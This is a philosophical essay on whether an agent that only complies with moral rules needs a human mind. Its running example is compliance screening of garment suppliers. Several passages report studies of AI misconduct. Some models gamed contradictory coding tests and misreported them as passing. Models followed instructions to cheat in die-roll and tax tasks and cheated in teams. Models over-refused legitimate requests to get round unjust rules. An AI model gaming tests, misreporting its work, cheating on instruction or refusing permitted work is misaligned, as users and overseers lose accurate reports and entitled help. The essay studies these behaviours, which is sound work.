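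Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the idea that a machine should always do what a human ought to do in the same circumstances, partly because people can predict what the machine will do and may act differently as a result. Suppose a human buyer discovers forced labour in one workshop of a mill with 500 other workers. She may be right to give the owner a second chance, to save their jobs. But if every owner expects a second chance, more of them will risk using forced labour. A program that always ended the contract might deter them, and so rarely have to end one. It could therefore be right to install a program that does something a human buyer should not do.

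This is a good argument when the people who could break the rule know about it and can avoid breaking it. It is much weaker when the exception arises from something the supplier did not choose, such as a flood, a forged birth certificate or a bank's mistake, because a program that treats these as violations harms people without deterring anyone.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A company might have a program apply the rule in clear cases and refer the rest to a person. The objection is that an exceptional case can look routine, like Fuller's memorial truck, so recognising it takes the same judgement the program was supposed to do without.

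The best reply is that referring a case takes less judgment than deciding it. Deciding what should happen to a child at a mill requires weighing her prospects against the value of a firm rule, but a program can refer the case if it detects a sign that something may be unusual, such as records that disagree or a combination of facts it has rarely encountered. Some referrals will be unnecessary, but the program can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it can't tell a fire from burnt toast.

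But crude signals miss some exceptions and flag many ordinary cases. Suppose that a program checks 1,000 suppliers, 30 of which should be treated as exceptions. It refers the 100 cases that look most unusual, including 20 of the exceptions. A person then reviews 80 cases that didn't need it, while the program wrongly applies the rule to ten suppliers. Referring 300 cases might catch 27 of the exceptions, but 91% of the referrals would then be needless, and a reviewer who learns this may start approving the program's verdicts without reading them. The company could instead keep referring 100 cases and check a random sample of the other 900. But only ten of those 900 are exceptions, so a sample of 50 would more likely than not contain none of them.

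People affected by a decision can provide another signal by appealing against it, even when the program has detected nothing wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues include recourse among the safeguards for AI in this role. Appeals work best for suppliers who know about the decision and can afford to contest it. Workers whose employer holds their passports are much less likely to complain.

Some AI systems can recognise and report at least one kind of conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on programming tasks that included a contradictory test, so no honest solution could succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. The other three models cheated in 264 of their 360 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases. After such a cheat, a report that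 "all tests pass" is narrowly true, which makes the problem hard for the user to discover. Whether the user learns of a conflict therefore depends greatly on the model. A contradictory test is probably easier to recognise than a child labour rule that will leave a particular child worse off.

### A dog that disobeys

Guide dogs show that an agent can handle some exceptions without a human mind. At a kerb, the blind handler listens to the traffic and tells the dog to go forward. The dog normally obeys, but if a car is coming, it stays where it is or blocks the handler's way. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. They also teach dogs to refuse to walk off a railway platform and to steer around branches that are too low for the handler, even if the dog could pass under them.

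A guide dog that refuses a command to walk in front of a moving car must perceive the car, attend to it, and let this override a strong habit of obedience. It doesn't need to know why the handler gave the command or what the traffic laws require. On most views, the abilities it uses are mental, so the example supports the claim that handling exceptions needs no humanlike mind, but not the claim that it needs no mind. For a simple danger, even the dog's abilities may be unnecessary. A lift can be built to stay still while its doors are open, whichever button is pressed. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that receive unsafe commands, includes a simple policy of refusing on the basis of risk. The dog's advantage is that it recognises many forms of danger, including some its trainers never rehearsed.

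But people chose which dangers justified disobedience, so in effect they taught the dog a longer rule, to obey unless obeying would put the handler in physical danger. A guide dog would still lead its handler to a bank he meant to rob. The example is therefore encouraging for a company that can specify in advance which harms justify disobedience, but much less so for one that needs its system to recognise a new kind of wrong.

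According to Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, the philosopher John Sullins thinks that a guide dog deserves moral praise along with its trainer, and that robots might similarly share responsibility. Balogh replies that trainers can only shape a dog's existing dispositions, whereas people design a machine's nature from the beginning. That difference may matter for responsibility, but it seems to matter little to a handler who needs the dog to stop, since a machine that stopped as reliably would protect him equally well.

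### People who made no exceptions

Having a human mind does not ensure that someone will make an exception when one is needed. The political theorist Hannah Arendt attended the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to ghettos and death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described him as thoughtless, meaning that he seemed unable to think from anyone else's standpoint and relied on official clichés. He was not stupid, and he claimed to have lived by Kant's moral philosophy. Arendt reports that he had twice made exceptions, helping a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple, and that under cross-examination he apologised for these as lapses from duty.

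Arendt rejected Eichmann's defence that he had only obeyed. She argued that adults, unlike children, can withdraw their support from an authority, so "in politics obedience and support are the same". If she was right, nobody can leave the moral decision entirely to others, because anyone who carries out a policy helps to sustain it. This is a serious objection to dividing moral work neatly between people who decide and people who comply. It applies more directly to the people who install and run a program than to the program itself, which supports nothing in Arendt's sense.

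Many historians dispute Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth, drawing on what he wrote and said in Argentina before his capture, presents him as a committed Nazi who played the dutiful official in court. If she is right, he is a poor example of thoughtless obedience, but he still had a human mind and either did not recognise or did not care that the orders were monstrous.

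The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is closer to ordinary compliance work. The tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and the parents pay the rest. For years, officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not show she had paid her full share lost the whole allowance. If childcare cost €12,000 and the allowance covered €10,000, a mother who could prove she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000 had to repay the entire €10,000. Such demands pushed many families into severe debt.

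A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed the parents, and that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, had upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it held instead that the tax administration could set a proportionate amount. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the court accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Its judges were trained and capable of compassion, but they took years to recognise that the law left room for equity.

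In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A company that plans to have its program refer difficult cases to a person should therefore also ask whether that person will have the authority and willingness to act.

The scandal does not show that a machine would have done better. The tax administration used software to help select applications for checking, and a program built on the all-or-nothing reading would have applied it more consistently. The eventual correction also came from people, including parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament.

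### Who carries out an instruction to cheat?

Unlike these historical cases, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares people with machines. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each reported roll earned them its value in cents, so someone who wanted to cheat fully would ask the agent to report ten sixes. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer had wanted. Language models received the same instructions.

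Another study used a tax-reporting task instead of die rolls. The instruction writers first earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then told an agent how much to declare. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting reduced the amount the charity received. This time, 869 people acted as agents.

People and the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, people obeyed in only about 25% to 40% of cases across the two studies, although refusing could cost them their bonus. The models obeyed in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. This difference persisted when people and models received each other's instructions, so the wording did not cause it.

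Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest about the die rolls, but the three newer models still usually cheated. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, particularly when it came at the end of the user's own instruction. So the models were mostly honest once someone had told them exactly what honesty required in this task. Many of the human agents had worked out without such a message that they should not carry out the instruction, a judgment that a mere complier leaves to others.

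How people gave instructions also affected how honest they were. In two earlier studies by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about half when they chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". With the dial, there may be no earlier moral decision for the machine to uphold, because a person can turn it towards profit without explicitly deciding to cheat, and a simple program that follows the dial doesn't decide anything either.

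The amounts of money were tiny, and people may behave differently when a job is at stake. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which used a different set-up, suggests that the results would vary widely. Its AI agents worked in teams and had an opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when a teammate was silent, 45% when the teammate was honest and 98% when the teammate was deviant. The claim that machines carry out instructions to cheat is therefore too general. A company would have to test the model it meant to use, both alone and in a team.

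### Upholding rules that deserve no support

A model can also go wrong by refusing too readily. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help in getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that ought to have an exception in the user's case, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status. They tested 18 versions of language models on 1,290 invented cases, including a control group in which the rule was just and fairly applied. The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests where the rule did not deserve compliance. They helped with the remaining 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control requests, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent.

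Caution about dangerous information explains some of the models' refusals, but they declined 59.6% of the time even when a helpful answer needed no such information. They were least likely to help when the rule was valid and the user had a compelling reason for an exception, which is the situation Aristotle had in mind.

A chatbot cannot verify a user's account, and someone who wants to evade a fair rule can easily invent a cruel landlord. This seems a reasonable excuse for some refusals, especially where a mistake would hurt a third party. It is less convincing here because Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust, and removed those where the method of evasion gave the model an independent reason to refuse.

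Making models more willing to help would not be enough. Grok 4 helped with the most requests to get round bad rules, at 58%, but it also helped people evade good rules in a third of the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than about 11% of the requests involving bad rules. Neither Grok 4's permissiveness nor the GPT-5.4 models' strictness amounted to judging which rules deserved compliance.

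In 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, and they often refused anyway. That figure is probably too high, because another language model classified the answers and human reviewers thought it gave too much credit for such discussion. Still, the result suggests that noticing an exception is not always the main difficulty. If a system can describe what is wrong with a rule but its owner does not trust it to set the rule aside, it could send that description to someone who can authorize an exception.

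## Whether an agent that only complies is a moral agent

Suppose a screening program at the garment company gets everything right for a year. A human inspector with the same record would deserve praise, and if she had approved a mill to please her boss, she would deserve blame. It is not obvious that praise or blame makes sense for the program.

In philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can appropriately be praised or blamed. According to Brey (2014), most definitions emphasise three features: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to meet moral standards; and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. The company expects the program's results to meet a standard, but it also expects this of its fire extinguishers, so the expectation alone doesn't make the program a moral agent. It is much harder to say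 whether the program could have the other two features.

### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even children, the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant said that such conduct conforms with duty but is not done from duty, and so has no moral worth, meaning that the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for it.

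This distinction is stricter than the one between conforming to a rule and following it. The shopkeeper follows a rule about prices, but he does it for the money. Kant also doubted that people could ever be certain of their own motives, so an employer has little hope of checking an inspector's motives.

More recent philosophers agree with Kant that motives matter but disagree with him about which ones count. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape slavery although he believes it is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits argues similarly in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010) that an act has moral worth when the reasons that motivate it coincide with the reasons that justify it.

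If they are right, even a human being may earn no credit for keeping a rule just because it is the rule. Dropping a mill is justified because its owner coerces people. An inspector who drops it only because the company's code says so acts for a different reason. She might reply that the company promised to keep to the code and that keeping promises matters too. That seems fair, but it helps only if she cares about the promise.

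Purves and colleagues used the same idea to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. They imagined a racist who joins a just war so that he can kill people he hates, though he kills only legitimate targets. Many people would object to sending him, and Purves and colleagues think a machine shares part of his defect because it cannot act for the right reasons either. Since a machine acts for no reasons at all rather than vile ones, they added a closer comparison with a soldier who is indifferent to the people he kills.

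Mindless compliance could therefore be correct and still have no moral worth. Nyilasy and colleagues can accept this, because a company doesn't employ an inspector to produce acts of moral worth. But motives have some practical importance. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, would presumably overcharge a child if he were sure nobody would find out.

### Morality without minds

The boldest way to make room for mindless moral agents is to change the definition. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue for what they call "mind-less morality", which requires neither free will nor mental states. For them, an agent must have three properties:

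- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to track. Suppose the screening program re-scores every supplier each night and adjusts its scoring after each inspection. A mill owner who sees only his score would find all three properties. The score changes when he sends in documents and sometimes when he has sent nothing, and over the year the program starts to treat the same documents differently. An engineer who can see the code would find a fixed procedure for turning inspection results into new scores. At her level the program isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that the same system can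 be an agent at one level and not at another.

They treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is "never clear a supplier that uses forced labour", a program that catches 18 of 20 such suppliers is evil, while one that rejects every supplier is good. The company could add a limit on wrongful rejections, but somebody would have to choose it, as with the cutoff. The threshold shows whether an agent has stayed within a moral limit, but not where that limit should be. The account therefore suits moral compliance, in which someone else sets the limits.

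Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is a source of good or evil. Responsibility requires more, including intentions. A dog can therefore be accountable while its owner is responsible. If an artificial agent does harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without asking whether it deserved this.

But "accountable" usually means having to explain one's actions, and a program that is accountable in the new sense doesn't have to explain anything. Much of the disagreement here is about words. "Moral agent" can be defined broadly enough to include the screening program, but that doesn't make it appropriate to praise or blame the program. Under that definition, a moral agent is only a system that does good or harm and that people should monitor.

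James Moor, a philosopher of computing, proposed a finer classification, which *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) summarises. The examples here are from the garment trade.

| Moor's class | What qualifies a system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences | A program that orders cloth from the cheapest mill |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers had ethics in mind | Software that blocks orders to mills on a banned list |
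| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical problems, works out solutions and acts from ethics | A program that works out what to do about a child at a mill when the code gives no answer |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A human inspector |

Simple compliance software is an implicit ethical agent. Like Kant's shopkeeper, it does the right thing, but not because it is right. A language model seems to belong somewhere between the implicit and explicit classes if it reads the company's code and decides whether an unfamiliar wage deduction breaks it. Such a model does more than block names on a list, but it only upholds settled rules and does not work out solutions to ethical problems for itself.

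Véliz denies that anything could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one. If that is right, no amount of skill at applying rules will make an unfeeling program a moral agent.

### The case for requiring consciousness

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from the ordinary link between moral agency and accountability. The argument has four steps:

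1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. To be accountable, an agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
3. These capacities, and accountability itself, presuppose consciousness.
4. So nothing without consciousness is a moral agent.

Himma takes free choice to require at least that the agent directly causes its own behaviour. If one person injects another with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, the drugged person does not choose what the anger makes him do. To know right from wrong, an agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also be able to identify the facts that make a rule relevant and apply the rule correctly in paradigm cases.

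A compliance officer identifies the relevant facts and applies the rule. So on Himma's account, compliance exercises part of the knowledge that makes someone a moral agent. This is a difficulty for the view that compliance involves no moral agency at all, and also for Himma's account if a program can do both tasks without being conscious.

Himma supports the step about consciousness by arguing that praise and punishment are rational only towards beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. This is persuasive about some kinds of blame, such as scolding. But blame can also serve to mark an act as wrong, demand an explanation or warn others. Blaming a company often seems reasonable, even though a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. A defender of Himma could reply that blaming a company makes sense only because its members can feel ashamed.

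Véliz's argument is about reasons rather than blame. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, keeps its promises and sometimes betrays its friends, but never feels sympathy or guilt. Its ability to do as much good or harm as anyone doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent, because a hurricane could do as much.

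Véliz thinks that an agent that only complies is not a moral agent. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires acting on something that matters to it. Nothing can matter to a being that has never felt anything, and the available evidence suggests that today's algorithms feel nothing. They therefore cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Because the robot has no desire to help her and no idea what aching arms feel like, her struggle is only an instruction to it, not a reason.

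Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the goals their makers set. Her example is software that helps low-quality, for-profit colleges find vulnerable people to recruit. These claims looked stronger in 2021. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, and Pattison and colleagues found that models often discussed whether a rule deserved compliance. Véliz could reply that such systems respond to text and still don't care about anything, but that reply depends mostly on the claim that only a being with feelings can care.

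A severely depressed father who has felt nothing for weeks might still get up to make his children's breakfast. His reason seems to be that they need to eat, although he feels no tenderness. So acting for a moral reason does not require feeling at the time. But the father knows what hunger is like, and Véliz requires only that an agent have some experience of pleasure and pain, not that it feel something whenever it acts. The example therefore leaves open whether a being that had never felt anything could care about anyone.

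### A robot that can't refuse to be good

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, leaves consciousness aside and asks what makes an agent praiseworthy. The central example is MU14, a service robot at a military base. Frank, a slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway that MU14 needs to go through. The robot believes that using its taser on Frank would clear the doorway, that doing so would be impermissible, and that it is right to treat this prohibition as a valid check on its plans.

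Podschwadek calls this acceptance of the prohibition normative endorsement. A robot that spared Frank only to avoid being dismantled would not have endorsed the rule, and neither would a robot whose wiring left it no alternative. Podschwadek argues that praise requires endorsement, and that an agent able to endorse a rule must also be able to reject it. An agent fixed to obey can't reject the rule, so it is good only in the functional sense, as a sharp knife is, and does not deserve praise.

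An engineer who wanted to build a praiseworthy machine would therefore have to build one that could decide to act wrongly. Podschwadek thinks such a machine might soon find reasons to do so, since moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict. A manufacturer could perhaps prevent the machine from questioning the moral rules, but then it would be safe without being praiseworthy. The garment company would sensibly prefer the safe machine, since a tool doesn't need to deserve praise.

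Praise may not require an ability to do wrong. A woman so decent that she could not bring herself to hit a child hardly deserves less credit for that reason. Susan Wolf argued in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) that a person can deserve praise for a good act even if her own good reasons left her unable to do otherwise.

This woman still differs in an important way from a robot with a fixed rule. Seeing what is wrong with hitting the child is what makes her unable to do it, whereas the robot would obey a rule requiring it to hit children just as rigidly. So Podschwadek's conclusion seems right, but for a slightly different reason. The robot has no sensitivity to whether its rule is a good one. An agent that upholds whatever rule it receives has the same defect, even if it could disobey.

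### Moral agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) answers Himma and Véliz by rejecting the claim that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be that agent. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, in which information is available for uses such as memory and reasoning. Like Véliz, Semler considers a zombie, but argues that it could have all four main capacities that moral agency requires.

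The zombie could act intentionally, because acting takes beliefs, desires and intentions, none of which has to feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief probably doesn't feel like anything to her.

The zombie could also have moral concepts. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. Similarly, a being that has never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

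The third capacity, responding to moral reasons, has several parts. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to recognize that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against going that way, and be able to choose differently because of it. Feelings often help people do these things. But people can also learn from a written report that someone is in pain, and they sometimes have to act against a strong feeling to do what is right.

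Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously involves feeling.

Véliz's best reply is that a moral agent needs at least a little experience of pleasure and pain, from which it can extend its understanding to other cases. Semler argues that one's own experience contributes less to this understanding than it seems to. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one. And someone who has only been sad should not claim to understand depression on that basis.

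The octopus example doesn't settle the matter, because everyone who finds it convincing has suffered and may understand an octopus's suffering only because they know what it is for something to feel bad. Semler acknowledges that the argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and aims mainly to shift the burden of proof. The argument seems to succeed against Himma, because he gives little reason to think that applying moral concepts requires experience. The dispute with Véliz is closer. The missing experience may matter less for compliance, though, since an inspector who has to recognise that a locked dormitory is coercive can do so without having been locked in one.

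None of this shows that an agent with no mind at all could be a moral agent. Semler's own argument supports only moral agency without a humanlike mind, because Semler's zombie has beliefs, desires and understanding, which most people would call a mind. Semler adds in a footnote that consciousness is even less necessary if Floridi and Sanders are right that something simpler is enough for moral agency.

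It doesn't show that present AI systems are moral agents either. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing systems cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, and that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence required. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for what they do. An agent might therefore act wrongly without deserving blame, and this could be true of some future compliance systems.

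The 2025 paper also describes someone who recognises moral reasons, weighs them correctly and acts on them, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, but doesn't understand any of it. This person is much like a mere complier, and Semler denies that such a person has moral understanding.

### Taking moral verdicts from others

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference, which is relying on others for one's moral views, even when the others are right. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes an example from Hills. Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend who is usually reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

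According to Hills, the problem is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, because she has the conclusion without grasping the reasons for it. Gudmunsen points out that someone in this position might not see that eating chicken is wrong too. Similarly, an inspector who knows only that her company forbids withholding passports may see nothing wrong with a mill that withholds wages to keep its workers from leaving.

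For Sarah McGrath, the difficulty is instead that people who want to defer well have to identify someone with better moral judgement than their own, which is very hard. People can check a weather forecaster's record to see whether she is any good, but there is no comparable record for moral advice. The garment company is better placed than Eleanor in this respect because the standards it adopted are public, as are many of the arguments for and against them.

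Other philosophers, including Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen, think the problem lies in how the deferring person relates to her own beliefs. A view she has simply taken from someone else may not fit her character or express her values. Gudmunsen uses this explanation in an argument about machines.

Gudmunsen imagines a "moral decision machine". Its designers collect a vast database of people's moral decisions and the facts of each situation. When the machine faces a decision, it finds a situation that was the same in all relevant respects and does what the person did. If it is negotiating with a hostage-taker, it might copy a cautious negotiator until the situation changes, when the closest match may be an aggressive negotiator who stormed the building. Gudmunsen admits that this would look erratic, but thinks the machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do. Because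 the machine would do this without a moral code, the example also counts against Purves and colleagues' claim that a machine cannot respond adequately to moral reasons if morality cannot be codified.

Gudmunsen still denies that the machine is a moral agent, because the machine treats what a person did as settling what is right, regardless of any other evidence. If such deference undermines autonomy, the machine does not act on its own values and so is not responsible for its acts. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must be responsible for its acts.

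Gudmunsen thinks that anything that responds adequately to moral reasons has moral understanding, so Hills's explanation doesn't count against the machine. That seems too quick, since Gudmunsen also says that the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons behind the decisions it copies. Under Hills's test, someone must be able to explain a verdict in her own words and extend it to a similar case. The machine could repeat a negotiator's explanation but would have to look up the similar case, so by that test it seems to understand nothing.

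The objection from autonomy is less secure. Véliz considers a woman who distrusts her deepest convictions and imitates other people instead, and says she is still a moral agent, though a less admirable one. If so, copying others isn't enough to disqualify the machine. A better reason to disqualify it is that it can't stop copying and think for itself, as the woman could. Gudmunsen calls the machine "morally blind" because deferring is its only way of responding to moral reasons.

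Unlike this machine, which is given a verdict for each situation, a compliance program is given a general rule and has to work out whether a particular mill breaks it. But the program is no better able to judge whether the rule is right. Gudmunsen suggests that systems trained on human feedback or human writing may also be deferring. Those systems would include most of the AI a company could buy.

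### People who merely comply

If an agent that takes its moral rules from others is not a moral agent, many human inspectors seem not to be moral agents either. Podschwadek considers a similar worry and replies that although people mostly act from habit and from rules they may never examine, they could examine them. Semler likewise distinguishes having the capacities of a moral agent from using them on a particular occasion.

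An inspector who applies the company's code all day without thinking about it is still a moral agent. Her individual decisions may have little moral worth, because she doesn't make them for the reasons that justify them. But if the code told her to return runaway workers to a mill, she could see that this was wrong, and she would deserve blame for doing it. A program that can't assess its rules deserves neither credit nor blame for following them.

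People can also comply for good moral reasons. Suppose an inspector knows that charming owners tend to win her over. She may decide to stick to the code because it is fairer to the workers than her own impressions would be. She defers to the code about each mill, but she has thought about why she should, and she does so out of concern for the workers. Arpaly and Markovits could give her credit for that.

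Not everything the inspector takes on trust is moral, either. Philosophers who object to moral deference usually don't mind people relying on others for facts, or taking moral advice they then think over. When a lawyer tells her about the penalty provisions of the 1930 convention, she learns a fact about a treaty. The objection applies only if she lets someone else settle whether forced labour is wrong and never considers why.

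### Who answers for a wrong result

Suppose the screening program clears a mill, and six months later a journalist discovers that the owner has been locking workers in at night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people are generally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Himma, Véliz and Gudmunsen would not hold the program responsible, and even Floridi and Sanders would say only that it was a source of the harm. So the workers have to look for a responsible person or organisation, and which one depends on what went wrong.

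| What went wrong | Who answers if a human inspector cleared the mill | Who answers if a program cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not mention locked dormitories | Whoever wrote the rule, and the inspector if she noticed the locks and kept quiet | Whoever wrote the rule |
| The directors told staff to clear doubtful cases | The directors, and the inspector if she should have objected | The directors |
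| The evidence showed the locks, but the inspector or program missed them | The inspector, and her managers if they gave her too little time | The developer or the company, if proper testing would have revealed the weakness |
| The owner hid the locks very well | The owner | The owner |

The mill's owner is to blame in every case for locking the workers in. The table also shows who shares the blame for the clearance. In several rows, a human inspector shares it because she could have noticed a problem and spoken up. When the program replaces her, the company may save her salary, but it also loses someone whose job included objecting.

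Some writers fear that machines will create responsibility gaps. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes such a gap, where there is no subject to hold to account, from the familiar problem of working out who is to blame when several people have made mistakes. Most of the errors in the table raise the familiar problem. The directors are still to blame for a bad instruction if they give it to a program.

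A real gap is possible when the program overlooks evidence that no careful person would miss. An inspector who saw a photograph of a padlocked dormitory and cleared the mill anyway would be negligent, but the program isn't capable of negligence. The developer and the company may not have been negligent either, if they tested the program thoroughly and had no warning of this weakness. But an error for which nobody at the company is to blame isn't always a gap, because a careful inspector can also make an innocent mistake.

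Systems that keep learning make this harder. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Letting a system rewrite itself is still the designer's choice, and the risks are fairly easy to foresee, even if a particular error is not. The same applies to a company that keeps using the system without retesting it.

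Semler's thesis argues that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. This objection applies even to systems that make no mistakes. It has little force if the company's directors have made all the moral decisions and the program only carries them out. It has more force if the directors have left a moral choice to the program without noticing, for instance by never discussing the cutoff.

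A company might try to close any gap in responsibility by naming an employee who will answer for the program's decisions. This works if she can inspect the evidence, change the settings and stop the program. If she can only sign what it produces, she is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

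The workers at the mill may care less about blame than about getting out and getting paid. The company can promise in advance to help anyone its program wrongly overlooks, whether or not somebody was at fault. Many legal systems already make employers pay for certain harms their staff cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. With a similar rule for compliance software, the workers would at least know whom to ask for help, though the rule would not make the program a moral agent.

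## How people attribute minds to moral agents

A program may fail to be a moral agent even if people treat it as one. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) describes a case from medieval France in which someone found a pig beside a dead child, and a court tried, convicted and hanged the pig. The court treated the pig as a moral agent, but that didn't give it any understanding of murder. People can also overlook minds. In an experiment that Gray and colleagues cite, people who had just eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews, though the cows' minds were presumably the same.

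So observers' opinions can't settle whether moral compliance needs a human mind. But they still matter, because they affect whether customers trust the garment company's inspections and whom people blame when the inspections fail. They also bear directly on the claim Nyilasy and colleagues make about observers.

### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested whether people think of minds as differing only in amount. Its website presented 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. In some surveys, respondents compared every pair of characters, 78 in all, on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. Other surveys covered six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. 2,040 people completed 2,399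 surveys.

Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together. The capacities formed two groups, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning, and accounted for 8%.

Agency made a large difference to some moral judgements, although its share looks negligible. When respondents chose which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). The pattern reversed when they chose which one it would be more painful to harm (0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience). Gray and colleagues therefore linked agency to moral agents, and experience to moral patients, who can be wronged. Respondents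 rated God high on agency and low on experience, so they evidently did not think that a mind able to plan and act must also feel much.

The supplement to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* lists how closely each capacity followed each dimension, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Six of the 18 matter most here:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |
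| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Desire | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |

Self-control and morality, which seem the most relevant to keeping a rule, correlated strongly with agency and only weakly with experience. This gives some support to the view that compliance doesn't require feeling, but the connection between agency and moral agency is partly true by definition. Morality is one of the seven capacities that make up agency, and the survey defined it as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. The survey defined self-control as restraining desires, emotions or impulses. If a screening program has none to restrain, a respondent could reasonably rate its self-control as low, even though Nyilasy and colleagues count the lack of them as an advantage.

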